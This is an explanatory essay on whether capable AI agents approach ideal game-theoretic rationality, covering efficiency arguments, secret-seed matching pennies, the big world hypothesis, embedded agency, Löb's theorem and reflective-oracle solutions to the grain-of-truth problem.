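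Yudkowsky's argument about the star assumes that the astronomer has only a line of reasoning, which a superintelligence could copy. But a doctor who has talked to a patient may know facts that the program could not work out by reasoning alone. Stockfish had complete information about the board, so missing facts cannot explain its mistakes. An agent can therefore fall short of efficiency because it lacks information or because it misses the consequences of what it knows.

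Forecasts of public events test the comparison with markets more directly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares an AI system's forecasts with market prices. On one set of questions, the AI was more accurate, and adding the market price didn't improve its forecasts, though the estimate of how much weight to give the price was very imprecise. On a harder set, the market was more accurate, but the best mixture gave the AI about a third of the weight and did better than either alone. If the market price implied a 60% chance and the AI's forecast was 90%, the mixture would be about 70%. The AI's forecasts could therefore be used to predict which way the market was wrong, even though they were less accurate than the market's. These markets are much smaller than the one for large American shares, so the results aren't evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about share prices.

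*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) seems to be evidence on the other side. It tested forecasts about business ventures and found that combining the best human's judgments with the best language model's did worse than using the model alone. But simple combinations can fail even when the human knows something useful. In the medical example, averaging the program's 10 and the doctor's 2 gives 6, which is much further from 11 than the program's own answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the others know.

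### A short proof that superintelligence is efficient

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's article offered a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. It has two premises:

1. An AI won't knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. By definition, a superintelligence is better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own predictions.

Suppose a human could predict one of the superintelligence's errors. By the second premise, the superintelligence could predict it too, and by the first, it would already have corrected it. So a human cannot predict any of the superintelligence's errors.

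The second premise depends on what "better" means. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* defines a superintelligence as either better than all humans by a wide margin or perfect in every cognitive domain. Suppose an AI correctly predicts its own errors in 90 cases out of 100, and a human predicts them in 60. The AI is much better at the task, but the human could still be right in 5 of the 10 cases the AI missed. The proof needs the AI to succeed in every case where a human would. If the definition of superintelligence guarantees that, it already contains the conclusion, and the open question is whether any real AI fits the definition.

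The first premise covers only errors the AI has noticed. An AI might never check for an error it could have predicted, because every check takes computing power that a bounded agent could use for something else. The AI may also lack a fact that the human has, as the program lacked U.

Even if the proof worked, it would establish only epistemic efficiency. An agent might accurately judge every plan it is given and still not think of the best one. To establish instrumental efficiency, the proof would also have to assume that the agent considers every plan a human could think of.

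### What an analyst may infer

If an analyst has good evidence that an agent is efficient relative to her in some domain, she should reject any forecast in which it overlooks an option she can see. A plan to defeat the agent will probably fail if it relies on such an oversight. She should also expect the agent to do at least as well as her own best strategy would. In matching pennies, she knows that choosing heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average, so she should expect the agent to do at least that well, even if she can't predict which side of the coin it will show.

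Failing to find an agent's mistakes is weak evidence that it is efficient unless someone has looked hard for them. KataGo's record against strong players didn't reveal the weakness that a trained adversary found. Such evidence also applies only to the domain and the observers tested.

Efficiency relative to the analyst doesn't justify forecasting equilibrium play either. Suppose several AI agents, each efficient relative to her, play the guessing game, and one of them, Ann, guesses 7. The equilibrium guess is 0, but 7 is right if the average is 10.5, and Ann may know more than the analyst about how the others will guess. The analyst therefore can't call 7 a mistake, and she would have had no reason to object if Ann had guessed 0 or 12. The other agents are as capable as Ann, so they may be able to predict her guess and win with a lower one. The analyst can't tell whether they can from her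 own failure to find Ann's mistakes.

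## Does the problem get harder when the opponents improve too?

Whether Ann's guess of 7 is good depends on what equally capable agents do, so her problem changes whenever they improve. Weather forecasters get the full benefit of faster computers, because the atmosphere doesn't become less predictable in response. In a game, part of a player's task is to predict the others, who may be using their own extra computing power to predict her or to stop her from predicting them. If most of the difficulty of a strategic situation comes from the other agents, it rises with their ability, and agents could keep improving without getting any closer to the ideal player.

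This argument applies less well to chess. If two programs each get a thousand times more computing power, each can search up to about four half-moves further ahead, and neither gains an advantage over the other. But both should make fewer mistakes by the standard of perfect play. The argument is stronger for games like matching pennies, where a player can do better than break even only by predicting the opponent.

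### Two players with the same budget

Suppose Ann and Bob are programs, and each has 1,000 steps of computation before it must move. Ann could predict Bob perfectly by running his program, but that would use all 1,000 steps and leave none for choosing a reply. If her budget doubles to 2,000 steps, she can do both. If Bob's budget doubles as well, running his program would again use all of her steps.

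The same holds for budgets of any size. Let T_A and T_B be the two budgets, and let d_A and d_B be the steps each player needs to turn a prediction into a choice. For both players to run each other's whole computation and still decide, two conditions must hold:

T_A ≥ T_B + d_A and T_B ≥ T_A + d_B.

Adding them gives 0 ≥ d_A + d_B, which is impossible because choosing takes at least one step. So at most one of the two can predict the other in this way. (Even with unlimited time, players who model each other completely can run into logical contradictions, which are a separate problem.)

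Predicting an opponent doesn't always require running its whole computation, though. The adversary that beat KataGo used KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, and still won most games when KataGo searched far more. The language models that beat simple rock-paper-scissors programs had seen only the programs' moves. Predicting a player with regular habits takes little computation, however much goes into the player's decisions, so a player who expects to be predicted will try to avoid such habits.

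### A secret seed

In matching pennies, Ann wants the coins to match, so she is the seeker and Bob is the hider. Bob has few random bits, so he uses a generator, a program that turns a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a long series of heads and tails. Everyone can read the program, but only Bob knows the seed. A seed of n bits has 2^n possible values.

Ann tests a seed by running the generator on it and comparing the output with Bob's past moves. Sixty past moves are enough to recognise a 40-bit seed. There are about 2^40 wrong seeds, and each has a 2^−60 chance of matching all sixty moves, so the chance that any of them matches is about one in a million.

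Suppose that nothing works better than testing seeds one at a time, and that Ann can test 2^b of them before the round, where b is at most n. Her chance of winning follows in three steps:

1. She finds the right seed with probability 2^b / 2^n = 2^(b−n). She then knows Bob's next move and wins.
2. Otherwise, she has no useful information about the next move and wins half the time.
3. Her overall chance is therefore 2^(b−n) + ½ × (1 − 2^(b−n)) = ½ + 2^(b−n−1).

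| Bits in Bob's seed (n) | Seeds Ann can test (2^b) | Ann's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2^20, about a million | 0.5000005 |
| 40 | 2^39, about 550 billion | 0.75 |
| 40 | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 1 |
| 60 | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 0.5000005 |

Ann needed about a million times more computing power to go from an even game to certain victory against the 40-bit seed. Bob undid this by adding 20 bits to the seed. One extra bit always cancels one doubling of Ann's power, because the doubling raises b by 1 and the bit raises n by 1.

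Bob also has to replace his seed from time to time. If he keeps the same 40-bit seed, Ann can test about a million new candidates before every round and will have tried them all after about a million rounds. If he changes it every 1,000 rounds, her chance of finding any particular seed while he is still using it is below one in a thousand.

### What the hider has to assume

Budinich and Fortnow (2011) worked out the theory behind examples like this in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*. Equilibrium play requires one random bit per round, and they studied what happens when the players have fewer.

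If the seeker, Ann, has unlimited computing power, the hider, Bob, loses heavily. Ann lists every possible string of Bob's random bits, crosses out those that don't fit his moves so far, and plays whatever most of the remaining strings predict. Each time she loses a round, she can cross out at least half the list. If Bob has 20 random bits for 100 rounds, the list starts with 2^20 strings, so Ann can lose at most 20 rounds. Budinich and Fortnow's result implies that she wins at least 0.8 coins a round on average, or about 90 rounds in 100.

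Working through such a list quickly becomes infeasible, so they also considered players whose running time can grow only polynomially with the number of rounds. These players can come very close to equilibrium with few random bits if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. The number of bits can then grow as slowly as the square root of the number of rounds, or even more slowly.

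The proof covers both cases. If one-way functions exist, so do generators whose output no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. A fast strategy that regularly beat such a generator could be used to tell its output from coin flips, so no such strategy exists. If one-way functions don't exist, then for any generator, some fast program can predict the output better than chance, and a player facing that generator would gain by using the program.

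*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the second half of this result to every repeated two-player zero-sum game that requires randomness. If one-way functions don't exist, a fast player can gain an advantage over any opponent that uses too few random bits. Bob's safety therefore depends on the existence of one-way functions, which cryptography also relies on and which is widely believed but unproved.

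### Parity instead of level

When Ann can test 2^20 seeds and Bob's seed has 40 bits, she wins half the rounds to six decimal places, the same result two ideal players would get. But Bob is far from ideal, because an opponent with unlimited computing power who had seen enough of his moves would win every round, whatever the length of his seed. Ann isn't ideal either, so an analyst who modelled them both as ideal players would predict the result correctly from a false assumption.

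The forecast then fails completely when Ann becomes capable enough to test 2^40 seeds, and succeeds again when Bob moves to 60 bits. In this example, the accuracy of the equilibrium forecast depends on whether the players are well matched, not on how capable they are.

In poker, Polaris narrowly beat professional players. The two sides were well matched, so a forecast that they would roughly break even was about right, although Polaris was highly exploitable.

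Some of this agreement is trivial. Two copies of any Go program that play each other and alternate colours will each win half the games on average, and so will two equally bad beginners. The seed example is more informative because Ann and Bob have different tasks. It also shows that being well matched doesn't require equal computing power. Bob can run a generator with a 200-bit seed on a cheap computer, while no computer could test 2^200 seeds. His skill at hiding has to match Ann's skill at finding. General strength is a poor guide to such skills, as KataGo's losses to a much weaker program showed.

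Researchers have asked the same question about memory. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) studies a repeated game like matching pennies between two machines, each with a fixed number of states. A machine's state determines its move, and its next state depends partly on the opponent's move. For this game, the paper improves on a theorem by Ben-Porath about zero-sum games between a machine with n states and another with f(n) states. Here too, the analysis depends on how many states one machine has relative to the other.

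Parity is much less useful outside two-player zero-sum games, because there may be no single equilibrium value to compare the results with. In the up-down game, Ann and Bob could reason equally well and still get nothing if Ann is wrong about Bob's habits.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), make a more general version of the argument from opponents. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, summarised a seminar in which Javed presented their "big world hypothesis" (Amii, 2023). He argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to act, even with unlimited data. Javed's agent lacks room to store the answer, whereas a poker player lacks facts and a chess player lacks deductions.

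Javed and Sutton hold that growing computing power doesn't remove this gap. Sutton gave the most relevant reason in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's interview with both men. He said the world is obviously more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. If there are ten agents of equal capacity, each makes up at most a tenth of the total, and that remains true if they all become a thousand times larger. Sutton added that what is going on in other people's minds matters to us, and that no simulation can supply it.

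He and Javed conclude that agents should never stop learning. Because agents can only approximate, they should keep adjusting to whichever part of the world they are in. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The weak point in Sutton's reason is that a larger agent isn't necessarily harder to play against. An agent only has to represent what affects its own best choice. If Bob always shows heads, Ann needs to store one fact about him, even if he is a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters. If he flips a fair coin, she doesn't need to store anything, because all her strategies do equally well. Javed's claim covers only "many problems", and the existence of other agents doesn't determine whether a particular problem is one of them.

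### An agent inside its world

Earlier attempts to make the big world hypothesis precise put an explicit limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the agent part of its environment, so that the limit applies to an agent of any capacity.

Their example of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its eight neighbours, yet the right starting pattern can carry out any computation that a computer can. An agent could therefore be a pattern in a finite region of the grid, taking in observations and sending out actions at its edge.

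Such an agent has a finite number of internal states, while the grid around it is unlimited. An agent with 1,000 states and no new input, for example, must start repeating itself within 1,000 moves, so some behaviour is always beyond it. A larger region allows more states, but never an unlimited number. The grid may also need several steps to carry out one step of the agent's computation, in which case the agent cannot keep up with events.

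Lewandowski and colleagues then defined a measure called interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a sequence x, and let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that does so when given y. An agent's interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Three agents each produce a sequence of 1,000 heads or tails. The first always shows heads. A very short program can output its sequence with or without knowing the past, so its interactivity is about 0. The second flips a fair coin. The shortest program for its sequence has to contain roughly all 1,000 results, and knowing the past doesn't shorten it, so its interactivity is also about 0. The third repeats 1,000 coin flips that it recorded earlier. Describing its future takes about 1,000 bits without its past but only a few bits with it, so its interactivity is about 1,000. Its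 capacity matters because it has to store the 1,000 results to repeat them.

They prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity lies between a fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, apart from constants. More capacity therefore always makes a higher score possible. The proof assumes that the agent generates the entire sequence, including its own observations. Observations usually come from outside the agent, so the upper bound seems guaranteed only when the agent controls what it observes.

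No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues used prediction errors in their experiments instead. Two copies of a predictor forecast the agent's behaviour, and only one of them keeps learning. The agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. An agent does well by behaving in ways that a predictor can learn but doesn't already know. If the learning stops, the copies are identical and the score is 0. They prove that an agent pursuing this score does worse if it stops learning, but this largely follows from how they defined the score.

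The agent in the experiments observed only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. When its neural network was linear, meaning each layer only multiplied and added its inputs, the agent maintained its score by producing a slowly changing wave. Widening the network improved the score slightly, and deepening it improved the score a lot. Networks with nonlinear steps, which most modern AI systems use, collapsed. The researchers note that instability in their training method may partly explain this. None of their networks had more than four layers.

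This work makes precise the idea that an agent inside its world always has a limit, but it doesn't show that the agent must play any particular game badly. A finite pattern in the Game of Life could play noughts and crosses perfectly, because the game needs far fewer states than the pattern could have. The experiments also contained no other agents, so they don't test Sutton's claim that the world is too big because it contains other agents.

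### Games that a better opponent cannot make harder

In limit hold'em, better opponents make little difference to the poker program Cepheus, which secures almost the fair value without predicting anyone. The rules limit how hard the game can get, so better opponents don't make the problem harder for a computer that can solve it. Chess and Go have such a limit too, but computers are far from being able to solve them. A player who wants more than the fair value still has to predict the opponent.

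In matching pennies, Bob can avoid the race over seeds by flipping a real coin every round. A random-number tool lets a language model do the same, but some of Foster's models often didn't use it. But randomness doesn't help a player whose moves are bad in themselves. A Go program that misjudges a ring-shaped group will lose it even if its opponent can't predict its next move.

Where players can gain together, they may not need to be unpredictable. Hubáček and colleagues found repeated games in which the players need only a fixed number of random bits, however many rounds they play, even though a single round has no equilibrium without randomising. This works when each player has some equilibrium that gives them a higher payoff than the minimum the others could hold them to. Players can then follow a predictable pattern, because anyone who departed from it would lose more in later rounds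 than they gained. Being predictable helps here because the other player can rely on the pattern.

### Leaders and copies

The budget argument applies to agents of similar power. An agent far ahead of its rivals can simulate their entire computations and still have time to choose its own move. It can predict them like any other part of its environment and use all its extra power to find better replies. This brings it closer to the ideal player's unlimited deduction, but equilibrium analysis may predict the results of its games less accurately than before, because it can win more than the equilibrium value against opponents who play badly.

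A lead doesn't help in every game. The leader can't beat a much weaker Bob who uses a good generator and a 200-bit seed, but a lead does help a hider. Budinich and Fortnow showed that, under a further assumption about hard problems, a player with enough extra running time needs far fewer random bits than its opponent. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so playing a thousand times as many rounds adds only a fixed number of bits. Such a short seed is safe only because the opponent doesn't have time to test every possible seed.

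Agents of the same design can sometimes avoid the computation needed to simulate each other. If Ann knows that Bob is a copy of her program, she can learn a lot about him from her own deliberations. In the game where up with left gives each of them 3, she can expect Bob to favour that result for the same reasons she does. Being equally capable helps both players in this case.

Even copies may have different information, and two instances of a language model rarely get the same instructions. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a change of wording alone altered how often Claude 3.5 cooperated. Ann would therefore need to know which description of the game Bob had received, as well as which model he was.

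Copies with opposed interests have good reason to keep such differences. If Ann has played the hider and knows that her program usually opens with heads, she can expect Bob's copy to do the same. Bob can protect himself by using a random number generator with a secret seed. In Budinich and Fortnow's model with limited running time, every player can simulate any of the opponent's strategies, but a good generator still protects the hider because simulating it without the seed doesn't reveal his choices.

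### When the race favours the reasoner

In the guessing game, each extra step of reasoning lowers the guesses by a third, so each step changes them less than the one before. If players are paid by how close they come to the target, a player who is one step behind loses less at each stage. A group whose members all improve will therefore end up close to equilibrium. In matching pennies, being a step ahead stays just as valuable, because a player who reliably does so wins the whole coin every time, however many steps both have taken.

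The outcome also depends on how much effort each side needs to keep up. Adding one bit to the seed takes Bob almost no effort and doubles Ann's work, so Bob has the advantage. In Go, the attackers have done better so far, even against the versions of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues trained to resist them. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the defender has to be ready for attacks that nobody has found yet.

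More capable agents may also have more options than the analyst included in the game. Bob's 200-bit seed is safe if Ann can only test seeds. If she learns to break into his computer and read the seed from memory, its length no longer protects it, and Bob has to defend his computer as well as choose his moves.

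## Can players who reason about each other all be ideal?

Bob's secret seed is safe only because Ann lacks the time to test every possible seed. An ideal player has unlimited time and can deduce everything that follows from what she knows. If she knows how everyone makes decisions, she can work out what everyone will do, including herself. But in some situations, no choice she could make is consistent with that knowledge. If so, the ideal player is impossible even in theory, and it makes little sense to ask whether AI agents approach it.

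### An offer that depends on the agent's program

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give an example they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An AI agent chooses between two options:

- Option A pays 1/2 for certain.
- Option B pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses option A. Otherwise it pays 0.

Suppose the agent is deterministic, so its program always makes the same choice in the same situation. Suppose it also always takes the more valuable option and is logically omniscient. These assumptions contradict each other:

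1. The agent's choice follows logically from its program and the problem, so the agent knows in advance what it will choose.
2. If it knows that it will choose A, it knows that B pays 1. That is more than 1/2, so it chooses B.
3. If it knows that it will choose B, it knows that B pays 0. That is less than 1/2, so it chooses A.
4. Either way, the agent does something other than what it knew it would do, which is impossible.

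A person would take A's 1/2, because anyone who takes B gets nothing. An omniscient agent can't settle on A, because it would know that B was then worth 1. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard of rationality under which bounded agents learn to take A.

More computing power doesn't help here, though it would help with another of their examples, a bet on a very distant binary digit of π. No real agent can compute the digit, but an omniscient one would know it and bet correctly.

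Giving up determinism helps. Suppose the agent takes A with probability p, and a separate run of its program determines what B pays. B is then worth p on average. If p is above 1/2, the agent should always take B, and if p is below 1/2, it should always take A. The two options are equally good only at p = 1/2, so the agent has no reason to change there.

Oesterheld and colleagues call their example extreme and unrealistic, but games between reasoning agents have the same features. If Ann is working out what Bob will do, Bob's surroundings contain a prediction of him, and he may gain by doing the opposite of what she predicts.

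### Programs that know each other's code

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers matching pennies between two deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, each of which knows the other's code. Ann again wants the coins to match. If she were going to show heads, Bob would predict this and show tails. Ann would predict that and show tails too, which contradicts the assumption that she shows heads. Assuming that she shows tails leads to the same kind of contradiction, so they can't both predict each other correctly.

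Ann might try to predict Bob by running his program. But if his program predicts her by running hers, hers runs his again, and neither ever finishes. This can happen even in games where correct predictions are possible, such as the up-down game. There, Ann could go up and Bob left, each knowing what the other would do, and both would get 3.

The economist Ken Binmore drew a general conclusion from this in *Modeling Rational Players* (1988), which examined what it takes to model rational players as computing machines. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he imagines that the machines begin by exchanging codes that describe them completely, so a perfectly rational machine should be able to predict the others. Some machines can do this as spectators, because they can run any other machine from its description. But no machine can predict its opponents perfectly and also take part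 in the game. In this sense, Binmore says, perfect rationality is "an unattainable ideal". Unlike the limit on two programs with equal budgets, this one doesn't come from a shortage of time, because Binmore's machines can run for any length of time.

Using a stronger kind of machine doesn't solve the problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Theorists study an imaginary device that can, called a halting oracle. A program with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but it can't in general predict another program that also has one. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hierarchy in which each type of machine can answer questions about the types below it but not about its own. Equally powerful players are at the same level of this hierarchy, so moving them all to a higher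 level doesn't help.

Game theory usually avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise, as in the equilibrium of matching pennies. But the theorist assumes that the players have correct beliefs about each other, without explaining how they could have reached them. Fallenstein and colleagues add that game theory treats players as special objects that the theorist has to list, although real players are physical things like rocks and clouds.

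### An agent inside the world it reasons about

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her own decision is one of the facts she has to reason about. A complete model of her world would include a complete model of her, which would have to be as big as she is.

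Standard theories of rationality describe Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so the environments it considers never contain another AIXI.

Self-knowledge can also make a good reasoner choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and gets whichever bill it takes. It first looks for a proof that taking the $5 would earn more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Such a proof seems impossible, yet it exists:

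1. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."
2. Suppose P has a proof. The program, given enough time, finds it and takes the $5.
3. P is then true. The program does get $5, and logicians count "if I take the $10, I get $0" as true when the program doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program's own logical system can establish this.
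5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. The proof therefore exists, and the program takes the $5.

If the program had too little time to find the proof, it would take the $10, so more deduction makes it choose worse. Demski and Garrabrant admit to rigging the example slightly, because the program takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof. But the difficulty goes beyond this program; an agent that is certain it won't take an action has trouble working out what would happen if it did. The usual formula for the probability of a result given the action requires dividing zero by zero.

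### Learning what the other player will do

Players who can't deduce each other's choices might still learn them by playing repeatedly. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using and revises these probabilities after each move. Suppose Bob's program repeats heads, heads, tails forever. Ann gives this pattern a 1% chance and thinks that otherwise he is flipping a fair coin. After ten rounds that fit the pattern, she gives it a 91% chance, and after twenty rounds 99.99%. If she had started at 0%, her probability would have stayed at 0% no matter how many rounds fit the pattern.

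Beliefs that give some positive probability to what the opponents in fact do are said to contain a grain of truth. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this is enough for Bayesian players to end up close to an equilibrium. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The players repeat the same game without end, and later payoffs count for less.
- Each player sees everyone's past moves.
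- Each player knows their own payoffs and chooses a best response to their own beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. (A slightly weaker condition also works.)

From some round onwards, play then closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the players needn't know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are Bayesian. The theorem therefore assumes a grain of truth instead of common knowledge of rationality.

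Some sets of beliefs meet the condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. The best response to any such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs include the strategy the other actually uses. Two such players either cooperate for ever or eventually both defect for ever.

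But suppose each player also thinks the other might be playing tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Their best responses may then be strategies that neither had considered. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about. A similar problem arises for machines with a fixed number of states. According to Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, every strategy that such a machine can play has a best response that another such machine can play, but there may be no such machine that can find it. The grain of truth problem is to describe a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

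### Why matching pennies is a hard case

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found an obstacle to solving the problem. In many repeated games, suppose players choose best responses to beliefs that are diverse in a sense he calls neutrality. Then each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. For deterministic strategies in matching pennies, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

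1. Let S be Ann's best strategy given her beliefs, and suppose Bob gives S some positive probability.
2. Let S′ be the strategy of always showing the opposite of what S would show. It is a simple variation on S. If the players' beliefs are diverse and alike in this respect, Ann gives S′ some positive probability.
3. If Bob plays S′, Ann loses every round with S.
4. But Ann's beliefs cover S′, so she learns to predict it. Her best strategy would then start winning, and her best strategy is S.
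5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so Bob must have given S no probability at all.

For example, S might show whichever side Bob has shown more often. A program that shows the opposite side from S beats it every time, and Ann should have considered that program possible if she considered anything like S possible.

Wyeth and colleagues list two conditions that the game being repeated must meet. First, no action can be at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. Second, a player facing a hostile opponent must do better by choosing second than by choosing first. Matching pennies meets both conditions. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't, because defecting always earns more in a single round, so the cooperative example above doesn't conflict with the theorem. The up-down game also meets both. If Bob wanted to hurt Ann, she would get 0 by choosing first but at least 1 by choosing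 second. The obstacle therefore also arises outside games of pure conflict. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result, proving that in a large class of repeated games no beliefs can at once be diverse, allow players to learn and include their best responses.

A rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games in which the players don't know each other's exact payoffs, because each payoff differs from the standard one by a small random amount.

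Suppose Ann wins 1.01 coins for matching heads and 1 coin for matching tails, and loses 1 coin when the sides differ. She is indifferent only if she thinks the chance that Bob shows heads is exactly 2/4.01, or about 49.9%. If her estimate is higher, she always shows heads, and if it is lower, she always shows tails. The chance that her estimate is exactly 2/4.01 is zero, so she almost certainly doesn't randomise, and neither does Bob. If both learned to predict each other, one would be losing to a predictable opponent and could do better by switching. So either they fail to predict each other or one of them isn't choosing the best response. Foster and Young conclude that in such games players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium.

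### An oracle that may randomise

Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a way to let players predict each other without contradiction. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program and a number p between 0 and 1. The program must output either 0 or 1. The oracle then

- returns 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p,
- returns 0 if the program outputs 1 with probability less than p,
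- returns either, and may choose at random, if the probability is exactly p.

The program in the question may call the same oracle, and this causes no contradiction because the oracle may randomise at the borderline. Take a program that calls the oracle to check whether its own output will be 1 more than half the time, and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, and if it always returned 0, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But the oracle can return each answer half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the borderline case in which the oracle may randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can answer every question of this kind consistently.

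Now suppose Ann and Bob both use the oracle in matching pennies. Ann asks it whether Bob shows heads more than half the time, and she shows heads if it returns 1 and tails if it returns 0. Bob asks the same about Ann, but he shows tails if it returns 1 and heads if it returns 0. If Bob showed heads more than half the time, Ann would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails, which is a contradiction. If he showed heads less than half the time, Ann would always show tails, so Bob would always show heads, again a contradiction. Bob must therefore show heads exactly half the time, and the same reasoning applies to Ann. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since neither program flips a coin.

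In general, programs that use a shared reflective oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium. For every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads them to it. In the up-down game, one oracle would lead Ann and Bob to up with left, and another to down with right. Because the shared oracle determines the equilibrium, neither has to guess what the other expects.

### Beliefs that cover equally powerful opponents

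Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their possible players are all the programs that can flip coins and call one particular reflective oracle. If a program sometimes runs forever without choosing a move, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. Ann believes that Bob is one of these programs and gives each a positive probability.

Ann's overall forecast of Bob's next move averages the forecasts of all these programs, weighted by their probabilities. Leike and colleagues prove that a program with the oracle can produce this average, and that another such program can play a best response to it. Ann's best strategy is therefore on Bob's list of programs she might be, and Bob's is on Ann's list. Each list also includes every strategy that an ordinary program can play, so it is far larger than the earlier set for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

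Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorems assume that for every randomising strategy the players consider, they also consider a deterministic one that only takes actions the first takes with reasonable probability. This set violates that assumption because it contains a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what program number t would do and does the opposite. No deterministic program in the set can imitate it in every round. In the matching pennies argument above, the contradiction depended on S′ beating S every time. If S shows each side with equal probability, so does its opposite, and Ann still wins half the rounds.

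They reply to Foster and Young that the set covers only payoffs that a program can specify, so nobody can shift a payoff by an arbitrary random amount. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value. This protects the construction from the objection, but it doesn't show that a program could specify real players' payoffs.

Players also have to know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann and Bob play matching pennies without knowing it. Ann believes that if she ever departs from the repeating sequence heads, heads, tails, she will probably get nothing forever after. Bob believes the same will happen to him if he ever shows tails. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds and Bob one third. Bob could win every round by reversing Ann's sequence, but his belief keeps him from trying. Both players' beliefs contain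 a grain of truth, and both choose the best response to them, yet they never reach an equilibrium.

Leike and colleagues remedy this with Thompson sampling. The player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player try things that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1, even in a game they didn't know at the start. But they reach equilibrium by deliberately experimenting, whereas the ideal player always chooses the best action given its beliefs.

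### How much of this a computer could do

Wyeth and colleagues report that the 2016 paper focused on unknown games and didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the proof for known repeated games, where the players don't need Thompson sampling. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up randomising almost evenly.

They also show that some of the strategies and beliefs involved are "limit-computable", as Leike and colleagues had found for the oracle itself. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled. For example, to predict whether a program ever stops, a computer can run it, guess "never stops" for as long as it keeps going, and change the guess if it stops. The guess always ends up correct, but if the program is still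 running after a year, nobody knows whether the guess is final.

Leike and colleagues describe a search for the oracle that fills in a table of approximate answers to the first k questions. It checks the table by running the programs in those questions for k steps, then moves on to k + 1. If it can't extend the table consistently, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each answer changes only a limited number of times before settling. Leike and colleagues also show that no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, although such an oracle is too weak to solve the halting problem.

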